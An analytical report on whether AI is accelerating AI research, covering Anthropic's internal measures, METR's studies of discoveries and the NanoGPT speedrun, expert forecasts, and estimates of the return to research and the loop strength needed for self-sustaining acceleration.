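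For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic looked at two kinds of evidence. One was its own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmark results and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 5 was the first Opus-class model to score above the old trend. Anthropic did not regard this as an acceleration beyond the one it had seen with Mythos Preview, though it called the picture inconclusive.

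The other evidence came from internal measures that combine estimates of staff productivity with records of their output and AI use. Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, but not enough for a sustained doubling of its overall progress. The gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement. Staff also adopted Opus 5 less eagerly than Anthropic would have expected if it were a large practical advance on Mythos 5.

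Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 in September. It found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI, and judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Its index of AI research led by Claude had reached 26 per cent in August, so AI can lead a substantial share of the work without such a doubling.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. If progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested, it takes 3.5 times the labour with compute unchanged. In the earlier example, where labour has an exponent of 0.5 in research effort and effort has an exponent of 0.5 in progress, it takes 16 times the labour. Anthropic's staff could therefore be several times as productive as they would be without AI, and the company's pace of progress might still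 not have doubled.

A sustained doubling also measures speed rather than the strength of the feedback loop, so it suits a company that wants to know whether its research has become dangerously fast. To find out whether progress will keep accelerating, the company would have to track how the speed-up changes from one model to the next.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons, and its automated research tasks no longer help measure progress because recent models beat the highest human thresholds on all but two. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the tests of autonomy are saturated and that the company is "going on vibes". Daily users' impressions are still relevant evidence, but developers have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work, so these impressions are a poor way to tell a 1.5x speed-up from a 2x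 one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company shared some unpublished results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Discoveries in public

Some kinds of progress leave a public record independent of companies' disclosures. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected time series of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026. They counted all discoveries, whether or not anybody credited AI, so the totals would include both AI's autonomous work and work by people using AI. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes to remain.

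Security flaws show by far the clearest change.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18, perhaps 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

The rise extends beyond trivial flaws. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number of flaws rated above low severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. But between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck's count of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10 per cent, while all reported flaws increased by 45 per cent. This gap may exist partly because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

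Finding more flaws does not necessarily mean that each hour of searching yields more, because people have also spent much more on the search. Anthropic alone announced donations of up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing flaws. Like the ECI, the counts combine higher productivity with greater effort.

METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. Lists of famous open problems are a stricter test. In 2026, AI helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and to settle one problem and half of another on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green. Before that, mathematicians had solved just under two of Green's problems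 a year. Solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős have become more frequent, but their dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

Algorithmic progress matters most for the feedback loop, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series that track it. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, and none of its gains is credited to AI. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving optimisation problems, became 13.1 per cent faster in its 2024 release and 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. An AI system set a record for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, cutting the time by about 23 per cent from 2.59 seconds, but people had made gains of similar size before.

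METR finds this puzzling because one team reported in January 2026 that a simple AI method had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Perhaps people spend far less on applying AI to these algorithms than on applying it to security flaws, or perhaps AI is worse at improving these algorithms. The series may also have too few data points to show a change. Gurobi releases one version a year, and the compression contest in METR's sample has had no new record since October 2023.

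AI companies may also keep their best improvements secret. But secret improvements would still make the companies' models better or cheaper, so any large improvements should eventually show up in the ECI or in prices. Some announced improvements have had only a small overall effect. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important calculation in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

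### What people and agents added to the NanoGPT speedrun

Of METR's seven series on algorithms, the NanoGPT speedrun is closest to the work of AI laboratories, and its records are detailed enough to compare the contributions of people and agents. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records with help from Claude Code. Over 22 months, 36 contributors had made training 31 times faster.

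METR sorted the records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas made it a further 1.5 times faster or so. Methods taken directly from a paper or a library made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented in the contest, the Muon optimizer, but a third of the later records did.

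Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. All four agents were specialised research systems, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to conclude that agents find only shallow improvements, as the apple-picking model would predict, and METR notes that they look much like a random sample of recent human records. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them.

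The official credits may also miss much of AI's influence. METR counted five contributions by AI by August. It also observed that the contest made little progress between January and August 2025 but progressed regularly from September, and thought contestants might have used AI without saying so. Shallow ideas produced most of the 31-fold speed-up, so agents could raise the pace considerably without inventing anything like Muon, at least until those ideas ran low.

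Later results from a separate track of the contest show how quickly agents are improving. Contestants on this track may change only the optimizer and some related settings, and they try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks in the spring, carrying out about 10,000 training runs and using about 14,000 hours of processor time. The better agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human baseline of 2,990.

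That is a gain of 2 per cent, and people have since made much larger gains. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600 steps and the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726. From a starting point of 3,290 steps, Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record, while Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent. Fable 5 worked for nearly nine days and Opus 4.8 for three, which may explain part of the difference.

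### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general) how likely a dramatic acceleration was. METR published the results in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

The question concerned effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024, making progress at least three times as fast.

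The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought a rapid acceleration was most likely in post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful system, and unlikely in physical compute growth. As a rough comparison, three times the ECI's pace before April 2024 would be about 24 points a year, well above the recent rate of about 15.

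METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The conditional forecasts are more useful, because they show which evidence would change the forecasters' minds. Neither group expected to learn much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many participants already expected this by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The experts gave it better than even odds only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

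## Whether the measured gains are large enough for self-sustaining acceleration

The forecasters in METR's study relied on judgement to estimate how likely a rapid acceleration was. Another approach is to estimate the loop strength and see whether it exceeds 1. This estimate requires three numbers: the return to research, the gain in research effort per capability point, and the points that each e-fold of algorithmic efficiency adds to the index. Past progress provides some evidence on the return to research, because people improved algorithms for decades with little help from AI.

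### Historical estimates of the return to research

If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, so if efficiency and effort both triple every year, the return is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort triples, the return is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

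Estimates of algorithmic progress span that whole range. Cunningham and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole process of making a model, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate a factor of 3.5 per year, and Ho (2026) estimates 10.

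Dividing growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of the return. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on the chess program Stockfish, measuring research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives a return of 2.4. But the method assumes steady growth, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones model to the detailed record, they got a return of 0.83, which is about a third as large and below 1.

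For most other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of progress per field. They started from a very wide range of possible returns and narrowed it with that single observation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects further estimates by Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
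|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
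| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Language models are the most relevant case, and their whole range is above 1. However, Ho and Whitfill consider the data behind such estimates, including their own, to be weak.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting publications on language models. This leaves out work in neighbouring fields that contributed a lot to language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, total effort grew more slowly than the publication count, and the true return to research effort is higher than estimated. Ho and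 Whitfill also had only an average rate of algorithmic progress rather than a history, so they had to assume that algorithms improved at a constant pace.

The data for whole economies have a similar weakness. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the United States from 1948 to 2014, which are well-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Their estimate of the return, about 0.25, was close to the original. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations. The data could not rule out the implausible possibility that adding researchers had no effect.

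### Whether labour can replace experiments

Laboratories added both chips and staff in the years these estimates cover, but an explosion driven by software alone would have a fixed number of chips. Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. In their figures, staff grew by a factor of 2.3 a year (a log growth rate of 0.85) and compute by a factor of 3.7 (a rate of 1.3). Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort grew at a rate of about 1.15. Algorithmic efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes the return 0.96.

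If AI then multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same, research effort grows only a third as fast as labour. Even with research fully automated, the return of 0.96 gives a loop strength of 0.32. The more favourable estimate of 1.89 gives 0.63, and only the very top of its range still gives a loop strength above 1.

The one-third weight assumes that additional labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a laboratory with far more AI researchers could keep speeding up without more chips. Their other model accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as the best models grow. In that model, labour and compute are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about zero,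 so more AI researchers would add almost nothing without more compute.

The models differ in how they define experimental input. The input is compute itself if small experiments are informative, and laboratories have acquired a great deal of compute. If experiments have to be close to full size, the input is the number that the chips can run, which may not have grown at all. According to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Whitfill and Wu could not determine which model is right, and their data on wages and research compute were limited. They plan randomised trials to measure the substitution directly.

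### Progress that needs larger training runs

Growth in compute may also have produced part of the algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several scales. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes a larger training run. Other improvements, such as the switch to the newer Adam optimizer, helped about equally at every scale.

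The size of the effect depends on how much progress came from methods like the transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the transformer with about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a much larger role for scale. According to Tadepalli, they account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of 2.6 works out to only about 9 per cent a year over the eleven years.

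A return calculated from the full 6,930 is therefore too high for a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing, which is the case that the definition of self-sustaining acceleration describes. The laboratory's researchers might find methods that suit smaller runs, but nobody has observed how fast they would do so, so the historical return is a poor guide to this case.

### The threshold of 15 per cent

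Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless put the available numbers into the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and call the result very rough. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and experimental compute also roughly triple, so the return to research is 1. They leave out the compute that laboratories use to run AI for research, because its share of spending is unknown and was probably small when the tripling was measured. An e-fold of efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points. The condition becomes

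*1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1*

The gain in research effort per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a one-point increase, raised its research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, taken from Anthropic's staff poll. The gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or 8.7 per cent with continuous compounding (about 9 per cent with ordinary compounding). Research effort would have had to rise 11.7 times over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

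Even if the fourfold figure were right, the loop strength would be only 0.56. But if staff and chips kept growing at their usual pace, feedback of this strength would still eventually make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts this kind of case as recursive self-improvement, along with cases where capability explodes and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

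### How far the result depends on the inputs

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Only the combination of threefold progress and a 4x uplift comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The other entries are new calculations that use their formula and their figures for the growth of research effort (threefold a year) and the slope of the index (6.5 points). All percentages use continuous compounding.

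| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Rise in effort needed over 16 points | Loop strength at 2x uplift | Loop strength at 4x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 41.7 per cent | 790 times | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18.4 per cent | 19 times | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15.4 per cent | 11.7 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13.5 per cent | 8.7 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
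| 10 times | 2.10 | 7.3 per cent | 3.2 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The 1.5x and 2.5x rates are Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for pretraining at small scale and frontier scale, respectively. The highest median for value in METR's survey of technical workers was a 2x uplift. This amounts to 4.3 per cent per point, which is below the threshold in every row. A 4x uplift exceeds the threshold only if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

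That last combination is hard to reconcile with the index's history. At 6.5 points per e-fold, tenfold algorithmic progress would add 15 points a year by itself. The record ECI score has risen by about that much each year, which would mean that larger training runs contributed nothing. If training compute also grew 4.5-fold a year, a rise of 15 points implies a slope of only 3.9 points per e-fold, and the loop strength at a 4x uplift drops from 1.18 to 0.72. However, companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so it may have grown more slowly than before.

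The result is just as sensitive to the assumption about research effort. With tenfold progress and a 4x uplift, the loop strength falls back to 1 if research effort grew 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for coding inference suggests that effort has grown faster recently, although nobody outside the company knows by how much.

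Research effort also rises by less than the uplift. With the labour exponent of 0.5 used earlier, a fourfold uplift only doubles effort, so the 2x column applies. Even tenfold algorithmic progress then gives a loop strength of 0.59.

The fourfold figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8. The gain per point would be 9.9 per cent if the gap to Mythos Preview were 14 points, and 7.7 per cent if it were 18. The starting value matters about as much, since starting from the uplift of 1.3 that METR's respondents recalled for March 2025 gives 7 per cent a point. None of these corrections changes the result for threefold progress.

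A more serious problem is that 8.7 per cent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so the recent value could be above the threshold even though the average is below it. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 of the 16 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four. The average would still be 8.7 per cent a point, but the gain would be 5.8 per cent a point over the first 12 and 17.3 per cent a point over the last four, which is enough for a loop strength of 1.13.

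Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months between Anthropic's two staff surveys, which allows a crude test of this possibility. At 15 points a year, the ECI would have risen by almost 9 points in that time, so each point added about 13 per cent to reported uplift. This is much closer to the 15 per cent threshold than the average over the longer period is. But the two surveys are hard to compare, and METR's survey of technical workers implies only about 3 per cent a point. The case for a loop strength near 1 today therefore depends on the estimates by Anthropic's employees being almost accurate.

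### What full automation would change

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration describes research in which people still do much of the work. The more dramatic forecasts concern research done entirely by AI. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that happens, the question becomes whether r, the loop strength after full automation if AI labour is the only input that matters, is above 1.

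Forethought's researchers have done much of the work on this question. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4, and progress would accelerate across almost all of that range. Davidson and Houlden's later central estimate of 1.2 also implies that progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, but their range extends down to 0.4, at which progress would slow sharply.

In September 2026, a much larger group made a similar case to policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The group includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson. They think a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible but uncertain, and that governments should prepare for one now.

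The argument begins with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and models in RE-Bench used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. That implies 20 million researcher-days of work per day, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. This work would be equivalent to that of top researchers only once AI reached expert level at today's running costs. With present agents, many would find the same easy improvements.

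Chan, Winter and colleagues then ask how quickly such a workforce could accelerate software progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With research fully automated, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(−0.39), or 76 per cent, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

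This calculation deliberately leaves out limits on compute and data. But if compute matters as much as Ho and Whitfill assumed, labour's exponent is cut to a third and λ becomes 0.47. Each doubling then takes 2^(0.54), or 1.46, times as long as the last, so progress slows from the start.

The calculation also assumes that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers, which Chan, Winter and colleagues call potentially questionable. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, an e-fold of training efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, and each point has the same effect as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. An e-fold of training efficiency is therefore equivalent to between 0.98 and 1.95 e-folds of copies. By this rough check, the assumption is reasonable, or even cautious.

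But the same figures show that the loop strength depends heavily on experiments. With a return to research of 1 and two thirds of the weight on experimental compute, it would be only 0.33 to 0.65. With the return of 1.89 for language models, it would be 0.61 to 1.23. Automating every research task would therefore not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the laboratory would still have to wait for its experiments.

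Chan, Winter and colleagues write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues, who provide better evidence that gains are moving towards the threshold than of how close they are. Reported uplift is clearly rising, but the 9 per cent estimate that makes the threshold look near depends on the fourfold uplift, which is probably too high.

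### Better AI and cheaper AI

Tadepalli objects that all these calculations treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best AI researcher. He separates capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, meaning how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without enlarging the automated workforce.

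Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

*efficiency return = e / n*

*capability return = k × s × h / ((1 − σ) × n)*

Here e is the growth rate of AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, n is the growth rate of research staff, h is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, and s is the share of h due to software rather than larger training runs. The number k measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, and σ measures how easily more work on some research tasks makes up for less work on others.

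Tadepalli's central values are 0.92 for e and 0.86 for n, so the efficiency return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability he uses k = 1.31, s = 0.46, h = 1.93 and σ = 0.61, which gives a return of about 3.45. With this k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from a plausible range 200,000 times. In 56 per cent of the draws, the efficiency return exceeded 1. The capability return did so in 85 per cent, and both did in 49 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of draws.

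Most of the uncertainty comes from e. One estimate, based on the falling prices of open models that reach a fixed score on science questions, puts e at 1.17, equivalent to a factor of 3.2 a year. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale imply only 0.09. Knowing e exactly would remove 45 per cent of the variance in Tadepalli's outcome, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other inputs.

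The high capability return is uncertain because Tadepalli estimated k from the 96 tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. METR put these tasks together to test AI systems, and they may not reflect how research hours divide between short and long tasks. If very long projects take up a larger share of laboratories' time than of the suite, k is lower and automation proceeds more slowly.

Tadepalli's research input is also narrower than Cunningham and colleagues', because he counts staff but not experimental compute. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.15 for labour and compute together, the efficiency return would be 0.80 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out experimental compute, one of the biggest potential obstacles, and describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute.

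In METR's NanoGPT experiment, spending more on agents soon stopped helping, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback from cheaper AI is currently weak. This is compatible with Tadepalli's conclusion that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because his condition describes the long run. While agents can find only the easy improvements, running more of them adds little, and a more capable model helps more than a cheaper one. Efficiency becomes the limit once AI can do most of the tasks and progress depends on how many copies the chips can support.

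### Compute, data and time

Sceptics can accept that AI will become an excellent researcher and still doubt that progress would sustain its own acceleration, mainly because experiments may need too much compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. The reply is that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and that AI researchers might get better at this. Whitfill and Wu's two models give opposite results because nobody knows how well such predictions will work.

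Data could be another limit. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the web text used for pretraining seems to give a one-time gain. If he is right, part of the historical return to research came from improving data, which a laboratory cannot keep doing indefinitely through research effort alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028.

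AI laboratories have partly overcome the shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks. Much of AI research can work the same way, since an agent can test a change and measure the result, but in biology the feedback comes from slow and expensive physical experiments. A shortage of data is therefore a stronger argument against an explosion in general capability than against one confined to AI research and similar work.

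A training run can last three months or more, even with enough chips and data. In Chan, Winter and colleagues' projection, software quality doubles about every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast as today. That is too fast to train a new model from scratch for each doubling. The doublings would have to come from repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or from training methods so efficient that a run takes days. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.
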